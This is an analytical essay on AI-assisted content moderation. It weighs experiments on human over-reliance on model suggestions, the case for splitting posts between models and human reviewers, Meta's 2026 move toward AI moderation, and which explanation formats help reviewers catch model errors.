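GPT-3 is long out of date, and later experiments have complicated this result. The most direct challenge is Calabrese and colleagues' finding that Snapchat's professional moderators were no less accurate when given false tags. Other researchers have used newer models or tasks with clearer answers.

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table and a figure "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves, and experts had already determined the correct ones, so there was little dispute about the reference labels.

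Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. As the effort explanation predicts, they rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people more willing to accept any figure, right or wrong, with little net effect on accuracy.

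The kind of error made a bigger difference. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the definitions printed on the screen. A model's wrong verdict on a post will often be of this last kind, because the post does contain the offending word and the rule exists but does not apply to the case. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, though, so some participants may have missed these errors because they misunderstood the definitions.

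About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those with a favourable view missed more errors, while sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make people noticeably warier. A 75p bonus for the most accurate tenth did not improve accuracy, though a larger one might have.

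### Reviewing a model's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how far people's labels move toward a model's when they review its suggestions. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. For each excerpt, annotators chose any that applied from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" as a motive for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition, and no one took part in more than one condition.

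The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of GPT-4's labels headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a heading that attributed it to AI. For a fourth group, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the second group's condition with labels from Meta's Llama 3.1, and ran a smaller replication on conversations in Boston.

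Unaided annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, counting a label as chosen when at least three of the five picked it. Annotators who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The share of labels that all five picked rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%. Llama's suggestions had less influence, with at least three annotators picking 65% of them.

Annotators who saw the labels presented only as "Suggested tags" shifted about as much as those who were told the labels came from AI. This suggests anchoring more than automation bias, though some of the first group may have guessed the source. A test that attributed the same list to a colleague would separate the two explanations better.

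Reviewing suggestions saved no time. Unaided annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt, compared with 66 seconds for those who saw highlighted labels and about 78 for those who saw GPT-4's list. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which probably accounts for some of the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but the failure rate on questions that checked basic understanding, about 12% overall, did not differ significantly between conditions.

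The researchers then scored the models against the labels that people had produced. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions, although the model's own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A platform that checks its model against the decisions of moderators who saw the model's verdicts will overestimate the model's accuracy, perhaps without noticing. The more readily the moderators agree with the model, the larger the overestimate will be. Training a new model on those decisions would pass on the old model's mistakes.

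The labels also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people said they had based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

This experiment involved subjective labelling, however, whereas moderators enforce written rules. Untrained annotators agreed only weakly to moderately on these themes even without suggestions, and several answers could be reasonable, so moving toward GPT-4's choice was not necessarily an error. People choosing among 20 labels may also overlook some that fit. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their speakers, a model sometimes found correct labels that human annotators had missed. GPT-4's suggestions may likewise have helped annotators correctly identify some of the 15 extra excerpts about data. The experiment shows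 that suggestions strongly influence people's labels when the answer is open to interpretation, but not how often that influence led to mistakes.

### Reasons for wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The problems had definite answers that most participants could not work out for themselves. The participants were high-school graduates in five groups of 25. Each judged whether eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 were correct, without knowing that half were wrong. They received a fixed payment plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

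| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

Palod and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that one-sided reasons persuade people without informing them. People who read reasons for the answer accepted 3.8 percentage points more of the wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, but they also accepted 13.6 points more of the right answers. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 3.8-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the main text gives no significance tests. The paper's measure of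 "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group with no explanation (47.3%, against 43.9% with one-sided reasons).

The participants' opinions of the explanations are more worrying. Those who read one-sided reasons said 83% of the time that the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. A second model had written those reasons after seeing the first model's answer, so they could not have shown how the first model reached it. Participants said the same of the first model's own reasoning text only 56.5% of the time.

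People also differed in how much they could check. With no explanation, those who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of cases correctly, while those who said they could not solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly. Trained moderators probably resemble the first group on most posts. They may resemble the second when a post depends on slang or a local reference they have never seen, which is when they would most want a model's help.

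### When following the model is good judgment

Defenders of assisted review reply that agreeing with a model is not in itself a bias. A moderator who follows good advice makes fewer mistakes, and the better the model, the more often she should follow it. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates but the model were right 90% of the time, Palod's one-sided reasons would raise their accuracy from about 59% to 71%, still well below the model's own 90%.

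To decide between the critics and the defenders, a study has to score separately the posts that the model gets right and the posts that it gets wrong, and compare assisted with unaided moderators on each. In the earlier formula, *p* was the model's accuracy, and *a* and *b* were the assisted moderators' accuracy on those two groups of posts. Let *a*₀ and *b*₀ be the unaided moderators' accuracy on the same groups. Then

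change in accuracy = *p*(*a* − *a*₀) + (1 − *p*)(*b* − *b*₀)

The first term is what moderators gain from good advice. The second is negative if bad advice causes errors they would otherwise have avoided.

In the invented queue of 1,000 posts, unaided moderators got 850 right and assisted moderators got 893. The advice could have had very different effects and still produced those totals.

| Posts judged correctly | Assisted | Unaided, first possibility | Unaided, second possibility |
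|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 900 the model gets right | 873 | 780 | 830 |
| Of the 100 the model gets wrong | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Total | 893 | 850 | 850 |

In the first possibility, the advice prevented 93 errors and caused 50, so the critics are right that suggestions spread the model's mistakes, even though the moderators are more accurate overall. In the second, it prevented 43 errors and caused none, because the moderators would have misjudged the same 80 posts by themselves. Accuracy rises by the same amount in both cases, and the same 953 decisions match the model's verdict, so reporting only accuracy and agreement would not settle the dispute.

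None of the four experiments above compared aided and unaided people against independent right answers. Wang and colleagues had unaided raters but treated those raters' judgments as the right answers. Schroeder and colleagues had unaided annotators but no independent right answers. The Beck and Palod studies had right answers but no unaided group. The Snapchat study had both an unaided group and independent right answers.

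Group comparisons show only the net effect of the advice, but experiments that record each person's judgment before and after the advice also show who switched. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues for sorting those switches. The scheme uses only cases where the person's first judgment or the advice was right, but not both.

| First judgment | Advice | Final decision | Name in the scheme |
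|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Stays right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Becomes wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Becomes right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Stays wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Over-reliance is defined more narrowly here than at the start, because it requires the person to abandon a correct first judgment. For ratings on a scale, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the suggestion divided by the distance between their first rating and the suggestion. In the earlier anchoring example, moving from 2 to 5 after seeing an 8 gives a weight of 0.5.

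Calabrese and colleagues cite evidence that non-professional moderators often change their minds about a post's toxicity over time, even without new information. A study that records first and final judgments therefore needs a control group that judges each post twice without seeing a suggestion. Otherwise, researchers may mistake ordinary inconsistency for the model's influence.

Asking people for their own judgment first can also reduce over-reliance, since they rely less on advice after committing to an answer. *WhoSaidIt* hid the model's labels until annotators had chosen their own in order to limit this reliance. Over-reliance could therefore be higher on a platform that shows the suggestion immediately than such an experiment would predict.

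Hiding the model's suggestion also slows people down. In a small check for *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators who labelled emotions in short texts without seeing a model's labels took about 50% longer than when they corrected those labels. They agreed with the model only slightly less when its labels were hidden, which suggests that the labels had not influenced them much, and the researchers went back to showing them. Two people and 40 texts are too few to tell whether moderators would react similarly.

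Any of these designs also needs enough posts that the model gets wrong. Accurate models make few errors, so researchers may have to add some, as Calabrese and colleagues did. Moderators who see many of these added errors may then check suggestions more carefully than they would at work.

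## The case for giving the model some posts and people the rest

In assisted review, a person checks every post in the queue. A third view is that this wastes reviewers' time on posts the model already gets right. As calculated earlier, moderators who overturn 3% of a model's correct verdicts cannot improve on a model that is right 98% of the time, even if they catch all its errors. Rechecking the model on such posts takes several seconds each and, on balance, lowers accuracy. Supporters of dividing the posts would let the model decide these alone and have people review the ones it handles badly.

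### What a division could gain

Suppose the invented queue of 1,000 posts contains 800 ordinary posts and 200 hard ones, and the platform knows which are which.

| Posts | Model right | Unaided moderators right |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ordinary | 776 (97%) | 720 (90%) |
| 200 hard | 124 (62%) | 130 (65%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 850 |

If the model decides the ordinary posts and moderators decide the hard ones, the platform gets 776 + 130 = 906 posts right. That is six more than the model alone and 56 more than the moderators alone. At 18 seconds a post, the moderators work for one hour instead of five.

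Let *q* be the share of posts the model decides. On the remaining posts, let *h* be the moderators' accuracy and *m* the accuracy the model would have had. Then

gain over the model alone = (1 − *q*)(*h* − *m*)

In this example the gain is 0.2 × 0.03, or six posts in a thousand. It depends on how much better people are than the model on the posts they keep, not on how well the model does on its own share, because the model would have decided those posts anyway. If people also struggle with the posts the model finds hard, and do worse on them than the model, dividing the posts is less accurate than using the model alone.

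The platform also has to sort the posts before anyone knows the right answers. Google's pre-filter, which would have cleared 41.5% of a live queue, sorts by the model's confidence and lets the model decide only that a post is harmless. According to TechRound, Meta's language models were already doing something similar in early 2025, taking apparently harmless posts out of review queues when their confidence was high.

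### Meta's replacement of reviewers

In March, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Accenture is one of the companies that supply its moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

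Meta plans to divide the work mainly by subject. AI systems will take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their tactics. People will keep high-stakes decisions such as reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts. The company says it will switch to the new systems only once they consistently do better than its current methods.

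The announcement included early results. One system found 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating the most-impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%.

The *Financial Times* later reported that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted models to handle 90% of tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and was mainly meant to help pay for the company's investments in AI. Meta denied this and pointed to quality, saying that in its tests language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people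 on average and found 10% more violations.

Both figures are relative, so their meaning depends on how well people were doing. In the invented queue, the moderator wrongly removed 30 posts and missed 50 of the 200 violations. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, a model with Meta's margins would wrongly remove about 26 posts and miss 35 violations. It would be right on 939 posts, compared with the moderator's 920, but would still make about 61 errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. If the people in the test had erred at that rate, a model with 13% fewer mistakes would still be wrong in roughly 9 to 17 of every 100 removals.

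Meta does not appear to have published the method behind either figure. Its website gives no number of posts, no error rates and no breakdown by policy or language. Without that breakdown, it is hard to decide which posts the model should get. An average gain of 13% could combine a large gain on fake celebrity accounts with a loss on hate speech, in which case the model should handle the fake accounts and people the hate speech. The detailed results that Meta has released concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, so they would not help predict how a model would judge the post by the woman who repeated a slur shouted at her.

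Meta also compared its models only with people working alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether people who receive suggestions, or who handle only the hard posts, would do better than the model.

### The employees' objections

Some Meta employees dispute that the handover has been orderly. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Others complained that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, a criticism the company rejected.

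In November 2026 the *Guardian* published more detailed complaints. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who called the change "really a mess" and had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. Staff said the systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get a wrong decision reversed. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, reports that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds.

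*Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the same report, contains the claim most damaging to the case for dividing the work. An employee said that Meta was losing the full-time staff who handled complex cases as well as its low-paid contractors. If that is right, Meta may not have enough skilled people left to judge the hard posts, and dividing the work makes sense only if it does.

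Meta answered with the same two averages and said that users could appeal. It called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy "baseless". The averages don't disprove the employees' account, since a model can make fewer mistakes overall but more on sarcasm or in Turkish. The employees' evidence is also limited, because they spoke anonymously, during layoffs, about the errors they had come across, and people notice a strange removal more readily than thousands of correct ones.

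Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. This count doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on which cases reach the group and nothing in the summary ties the extra takedowns to a language model.

Published test results would help more. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for them within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and of sparing reviewers the worst material, and urged Meta to publish how its models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. The two averages are not broken down this way.

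### Willner's argument from policy

Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, gives a reason to expect that models will need less checking than they used to. Older classifiers, he argues, learned what hate speech tends to look like from labelled examples, without reading the policy itself, so they only approximated it. Whenever the policy changed, people had to relabel the examples, which took weeks or months. Platforms built human review and appeals to catch the resulting mistakes, a system that Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, calls expensive, slow and increasingly unsustainable.

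A language model takes the policy itself as input, so a platform can change what the model enforces by editing a document. On this account, people should spend less time correcting verdicts and more time writing rules clear enough for a model to follow. Willner doesn't explicitly say that people should stop rechecking the model, but if he is right, one of the main reasons for rechecking disappears. He also said in a 2024 talk, reported by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, that human beings are "bad at content moderation".

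Willner has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He co-founded Zentropi, which is building a platform for classifying content with AI. He says that its model, CoPE, is as accurate as OpenAI's GPT-4o at applying a written policy, although it has about 1% as many parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. In his main example, the system took about an hour to produce a labeller for requests to undress real people in photographs. The labeller did well on examples from X, but he had used the same examples to build it. He had not tested it on others and expected it to do somewhat worse on them.

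He acknowledges that the approach suits categories where people can reasonably agree on what the policy means, and may not suit highly subjective ones. He also notes that performance in many languages is hard to test. These limits suggest giving the model the categories on which trained people agree and leaving the rest to people.

Clear rules would not settle every post, though. A policy can clearly allow people to quote a slur to report abuse, but the model may still fail to detect that the woman is quoting one. The reviewer then needs information about the conversation, which a better-written policy can't provide.

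### Rules for when to trust the model

Before language models could follow a written policy, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested whether ordinary people could identify the posts on which a model could be trusted. In conditional delegation, people write rules in advance that determine which posts the model may decide, and its verdicts on all other posts have no effect.

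In one experiment, participants chose words to use as rules for reporting comments. A participant typed a word into a search box and read comments containing it, along with the model's verdict on each. If the verdicts looked right, the participant added the word to a list. The system would then report a comment if it contained a listed word and the model judged it toxic. Like moderators with a new tool, the participants never saw the correct labels.

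The researchers recruited 240 crowd workers in the United States and excluded six who failed simple questions about toxicity. Half worked on Wikipedia comments similar to the model's training data, and half on Reddit comments, which were new to the model. Within each half, one group saw the model's verdicts, a second also saw the words behind each verdict, and a third saw all of this plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most. A fourth group worked without the model and wrote keyword rules that reported every comment containing a given word, much as volunteer moderators on Reddit do with the AutoModerator tool.

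Each participant had to write at least ten rules. Participants earned a ten-cent bonus for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones.

On both sites, delegated rules had higher precision than the model acting on every comment (p < 0.001). On Wikipedia they were also more precise than the plain keyword rules, so people and the model together did better than either alone by this measure. On Reddit they did not beat the keyword rules. The model was much weaker there, with an F1 score of about 0.6 compared with 0.8 on Wikipedia, and a few slurs were enough to identify toxic comments well without the model.

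A plain keyword rule for "you" would report a huge number of harmless comments, but "you" was among the most productive delegated rules on Wikipedia because the model could distinguish insults from ordinary uses of the word.

Requiring a higher confidence score from the model did not work as well. On Reddit, even when the model reported only comments it scored at least 0.93 for toxicity, 58% of its reports were right. The researchers had once let a version of the model report comments on a live Reddit forum without any such rules, and the moderators asked them to switch it off because it raised so many false alarms.

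The list of the 15 words the model relied on most helped people write rules faster, but it made the rules worse on Reddit. The combined rules from the group that saw the list were less precise than plain keyword rules (p = 0.004). Participants apparently copied words from the list without checking them, including a common swear word that usually indicates abuse on Wikipedia but often doesn't on Reddit. Dividing posts between the model and people therefore doesn't remove the risk of anchoring, because a model's output can also influence the people who decide where to trust it.

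This experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Its model was built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and its participants spent about ten minutes on the task. It also tested only the model's share of the work, since nobody judged the comments outside the rules. The main measure was precision, which can be high even when the rules cover few posts. Still, the experiment shows that untrained people could recognise where a mediocre model was reliable. Moderators today could write such rules in sentences. They might tell the model never to decide alone on a post that appears to quote a slur, which would send the woman's comment to a person.

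### Korean comments and foreign moderators

*LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that gave people the other share of the posts. It was meant to help moderators judge hate speech from cultures they did not know, since many languages have few native moderators. The test comments came from Korean news and video sites, and Korean annotators had already labelled them as offensive or not. In an early trial, two foreign students marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive. Korean annotators had not, because Koreans widely condemn those who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule.

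In this system, GPT-4o first finds the cultural references in a comment, searches the web and writes background notes without giving a verdict. Three copies of GPT-4o then read the notes and judge the comment separately. If all three agree, their verdict is final. Otherwise, three people read an English translation with the same notes and decide by majority vote. In the experiment, these people were graduate students, two from Indonesia and one from Germany.

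The researchers chose 171 comments that required cultural understanding. The copies of the model agreed on 143, which left 28 for the students, 83.6% fewer than if people had judged them all.

| Comments | GPT-4o alone, average of three runs | LLM-C3MOD |
|---|---|---|
| 143 on which the copies agreed | 72% right | 78% right |
| 28 on which they split | 67% right | 75% right |
| All 171 | 71% right | 78% right |

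The whole system judged about eleven more comments correctly than GPT-4o alone. Roughly nine of those were among the 143 that no person saw. The most likely cause is the background notes, which also raised the model's accuracy from 67% to 92% in a test on twelve comments. Most of the gain therefore probably came from giving the model better information rather than from dividing the work.

Having the students decide the 28 split comments, instead of taking a majority vote of the three copies, gained four correct answers out of 171 comments, few enough to be luck. In the published scores, the copies were right on 12, 16 and 17 of the split comments, a total of 45 correct votes. Each comment had either one correct vote or two, so 17 must have had two. A majority vote would have got those 17 right, or 61%, while the students got 21 right, or 75%. Park and colleagues compared that 75% with 43%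 for GPT-4o, but 43% was the score of the least accurate copy.

The saving in labour also depends on how many people would otherwise judge each comment. Three students judged each of the 28 comments, so the system used 84 human judgments. This would save 83.6% of the work on a platform that normally assigns three people to every comment, and about half on one that assigns a single person.

The notes also seemed to help people. On the twelve test comments, three foreign participants went from 22% right without notes to 61% with them. The first score is below chance because they could also answer "I don't know". They saw the same comments twice, which may have helped them the second time. The researchers didn't have the students judge all 171 comments, so the study can't show whether the division is more accurate than people alone, as well as more accurate than the model alone.

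### Errors in the model's share

The copies had agreed on 31 of the 38 comments that LLM-C3MOD got wrong, and the system had no way to correct those errors, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement between copies shows that a model's answers are consistent, but they can still be wrong. Using different models didn't help in a preliminary test. A trio from three companies agreed on fewer comments than three copies of GPT-4o (78% against 84%) and was slightly less accurate when it agreed (72% against 75%).

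The unseen errors were largely where Willner's limits would lead one to expect. The copies' unanimous verdict was wrong 13% of the time when the original Korean annotators had all agreed on a comment and 45% of the time when they had split two to one, though the reference label is less certain for the split comments. The model was therefore least reliable on comments that divide people, but its copies often agreed on them, and when they did, the system never passed the comment to a person.

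Supporters of dividing the posts can reply that having people check everything would add more errors than it fixed. The model makes 24 errors on the 800 ordinary posts in the invented queue. Moderators who fixed 30% of those errors and overturned 3% of the model's correct verdicts would fix about seven errors and introduce about 23. But some errors matter more than others, so a platform might reasonably keep people on the most dangerous kinds of post even where the model is more accurate on average.

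For everything else, reviewers could recheck a random sample of the model's decisions without seeing what it decided. To estimate an error rate of around 3% to within one percentage point, they would need about 1,100 posts, and another 1,100 for each policy and language the platform wanted to track. Meta says it tracks each model's accuracy continuously after deployment, but it doesn't say how many decisions people recheck. Meta will also need new human judgments for training because, as heise online notes, its models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals.

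Appeals are a poor substitute for such a sample because they come from people who noticed a decision, thought it was wrong and contested it. A threat that the model approved and nobody reported would not appear among them.

### Moderators who see only hard posts

Dividing posts between the model and people also changes the work of the moderators who remain. Moderators learn from ordinary posts what a rule usually covers, and a hard post often differs from the usual case in a single respect. Someone who sees only disputed posts gets less practice at comparing them with the usual case, and a newcomer may never learn to do so. Neither of the two experiments on dividing posts followed people long enough to detect any loss of skill.

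In the invented queue, people were right on 65% of the hard posts and the model on 62%. If moderators lost three points of accuracy on those posts because they no longer got regular practice with ordinary ones, the whole gain from dividing the work would disappear. A larger loss would make the division less accurate than the model alone, and a company that wanted to cut its remaining reviewers could then cite their poor results as the reason.

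The change may help moderators in some ways. Meta's plan gives AI systems the repetitive graphic material, which few people would want to keep reviewing. A blind random sample would also return some ordinary posts to the moderators, giving them practice while checking the model. But in the invented queue, adding 100 of the model's posts to the moderators' 200 would still leave them with less than a third of the original work.

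### Complaints in the European Union

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act limits how far a platform can take this division in the European Union. Users can complain free of charge through the platform's own system if it removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. The platform may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

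The article applies to complaints, not first decisions, so a model may remove the woman's comment without anyone at the company reading it. The company must involve a person only if she objects. In effect, the law divides the work by stage, whereas Meta divides it mainly by subject and LLM-C3MOD by whether the model's copies agree. The duty covers complaints about single comments as well as about disabled accounts, which are Meta's example of appeals that people will decide. Meta's pages on the change don't explain how it will handle complaints about comments.

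Supervision could mean that a person reads each complaint from the beginning, or that a person approves a verdict the model has already drafted. In the second case, the woman's complaint would go back to assisted review, even though the model may already have misjudged her post once.

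## Whether the form of the suggestion helps moderators catch its errors

A platform that has people review a model's verdicts must choose how to show them. It could show the verdict alone, highlight the words behind it, add a paragraph of reasons, give arguments for several verdicts, or show nothing until the reviewer has decided. The same mistake can appear in any of these formats. Suppose the model wrongly judges that a woman used hate speech when she repeated a slur shouted at her. A good format would help moderators notice the error without making them doubt the model's correct verdicts.

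In the earlier formula, *a* is the moderators' accuracy on posts the model gets right, and *b* is their accuracy on posts it gets wrong. Some formats raise *b* but lower *a*, because moderators who question the advice more also reject more correct advice. Which format is better then depends on how often the model is right.

### Highlighted words

Before language models could write reasons, a moderation tool could highlight the words that contributed most to a classifier's score. Carton and colleagues found in 2020 that these highlights did not help people notice a toxicity classifier's mistakes (*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*).

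This result is unsurprising given what a highlight shows. Whether the classifier flags the woman's comment or one by the man who shouted at her, it will probably highlight the same slur, so the moderator sees the same mark on a wrong verdict as on a right one. The comments differ because the woman is quoting someone else, which no single word shows.

Highlights can still help moderators find a violation they would have overlooked, and may have done so in Google's pilot. Snapchat's tags, which also named each phrase's role in the attack, saved a little time but did not change accuracy.

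A language model's explanation can include context that highlighting doesn't show, such as who is speaking and why. But a model that recognises that a speaker is quoting someone will probably reach the right verdict. When its verdict is wrong, the reasons it gives usually support that verdict.

### A verdict with or without reasons

The fairest test of written reasons compares them with the same verdict shown alone. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, although the task was not moderation. In a field experiment with MIT Solve, a marketplace for social-impact projects, people screened entries to a 2024 global health competition.

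According to a UMass seminar abstract, 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries. One group worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with written reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that four human experts set the benchmark for a correct decision.

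Both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Screeners with AI were also 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when rejecting entries. They agreed more when its reasons were more persuasive and more consistent across the judging criteria, though a recommendation can have such reasons and still be wrong.

The model's explanations seem to have done more harm than good. Screeners deferred to wrong recommendations more often when the model explained itself, according to *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently*, APH Networks' repost of a Computerworld report. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that people may make worse decisions when an AI system explains its recommendation than when it only gives one.

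A model's reasons could be more persuasive in screening proposals than in moderation, because no written rule settles whether a health project is promising. A screener therefore has little to check the reasons against, while a moderator can compare them with the policy. The reference labels for screening are also less reliable, because four other experts might have chosen different entries.

Explanations helped in a different task, in which non-experts checked an AI's quality scores (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). With explanations, they overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong scores, compared with 65.8% without. They also accepted slightly more of its accurate scores, 95.2% compared with 92.9%. Because the explanations improved both *a* and *b*, they would have helped whether the AI was usually right or usually wrong.

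These studies may disagree because they differ in whether readers can check the reasons. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* reviews earlier research suggesting that explanations can increase overreliance, particularly when they are hard to verify. But a moderation rationale can be easy to verify and still omit what decides the case. The moderator can confirm at a glance that the woman's comment contains a slur without learning whether the exception for quoted abuse applies. A rationale would be more useful if it named the exception and the words that bear on it, though none of these experiments tested that format.

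### Arguments for and against several verdicts

A model can also argue for and against each plausible verdict without recommending one, an approach Tim Miller proposed and named evaluative AI. Raters who read GPT-3's two-sided explanations of hateful tweets gave average scores close to those of unaided raters, but the experiment had no independent correct answers to check the scores against.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* describes a larger test from 2026, with right answers and planted errors. The participants were ordinary users reporting illegal posts, not moderators. The researchers recruited 489 people in Germany through Prolific, a website for paid research, and kept 450 after excluding those who had technical problems or reported harmless posts. Each received £1.60 and could earn up to £2 more for correct reports and good explanations.

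Participants read a simulated feed of twelve posts, ten harmless and two that broke German criminal law. The researchers modelled the reporting form on Facebook's, which asks users in Germany to say which provision a post violates. The illegal posts covered prohibited symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred and drug sales, and both illegal posts a participant saw were of the same kind. One post inciting hatred called foreigners "parasites" and said they should be driven out.

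The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 150, all of whom chose from the same provisions.

- One group had no AI help.
- Another saw one provision already highlighted, with a short rationale.
- The last saw arguments for and against several provisions, none of them selected in advance.

In both groups with AI, the advice was right for one of the two illegal posts and wrong for the other, so half the trials with advice contained an error, far more than a platform would tolerate. The researchers varied whether the right or the wrong advice came first and planted three kinds of error.

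| Error | What the AI favoured | Example for a post inciting hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A closely related but wrong provision | Public incitement to crime |
| Overbreadth | A related provision that is too broad | Defamation of religions |
| Out of scope | An irrelevant provision | Forgery of data |

When the AI was wrong, the two-sided format still favored the wrong provision. The researchers gave that provision the stronger supporting arguments and played down the competing provisions, many of which had only minimal or placeholder text. Both groups therefore saw advice that leaned the same way and differed only in presentation.

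| | One recommended provision | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Users right when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Users right when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

When the AI was wrong, 111 of the 150 people who saw two-sided arguments chose the right provision, compared with 69 of the 150 who saw a recommendation. When the AI was right, seven more people chose correctly with the recommendation, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). This doesn't show that the formats are equally good when the AI is right, because the researchers' test could not rule out a difference of more than five points.

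The benefit of two-sided arguments depended on the kind of error. For near misses, the odds of choosing the right provision were about eleven times higher with them (95% interval 4 to 28). Multiplying the published estimates gives odds about four times higher for overbroad errors but slightly lower for irrelevant ones (a ratio of about 0.8), so the paper's statement that the advantage appeared for all three kinds doesn't fit its own model. People who saw a recommendation seem to have noticed by themselves that a law on forging data had nothing to do with a hateful post.

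A format that helps moderators catch plausible errors would be worth more than one that helps them notice absurd ones, because plausible errors are the more worrying kind in moderation. In Beck and colleagues' study, crowd workers checking greenhouse gas figures caught most typing mistakes but missed most figures that broke a printed definition. Wrongly calling the woman's comment hate speech is just as plausible an error, because the comment contains the slur and the rule exists.

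However, the AI's only errors in the scored trials were about which law an illegal post broke. It never called a harmless post illegal. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the experiment can't show how either format affects wrongful removals. The woman's moderator, though, has to decide whether her comment breaks any rule at all.

The experiment changed two things. One group saw a highlighted provision, while the other saw more arguments and no highlighted provision. The second group may have done better because of the arguments or because no provision was highlighted. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, highlighting GPT-4's labels in advance influenced people about as much as listing them, which suggests the arguments made the difference. A third format, with a list of plausible provisions and no arguments, would help to separate the two explanations.

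#### Time and the missing comparison

Participants took 32 seconds longer at the median with two-sided arguments, an increase of 16%. However, the main statistical test did not find a significant delay (p = 0.064), and a second, one-tailed test only just did (p = 0.0498). Both median times were more than ten times the 18 seconds that Snapchat's moderators spent on a post, but participants had to mark legal elements and write an explanation as well as choose a provision.

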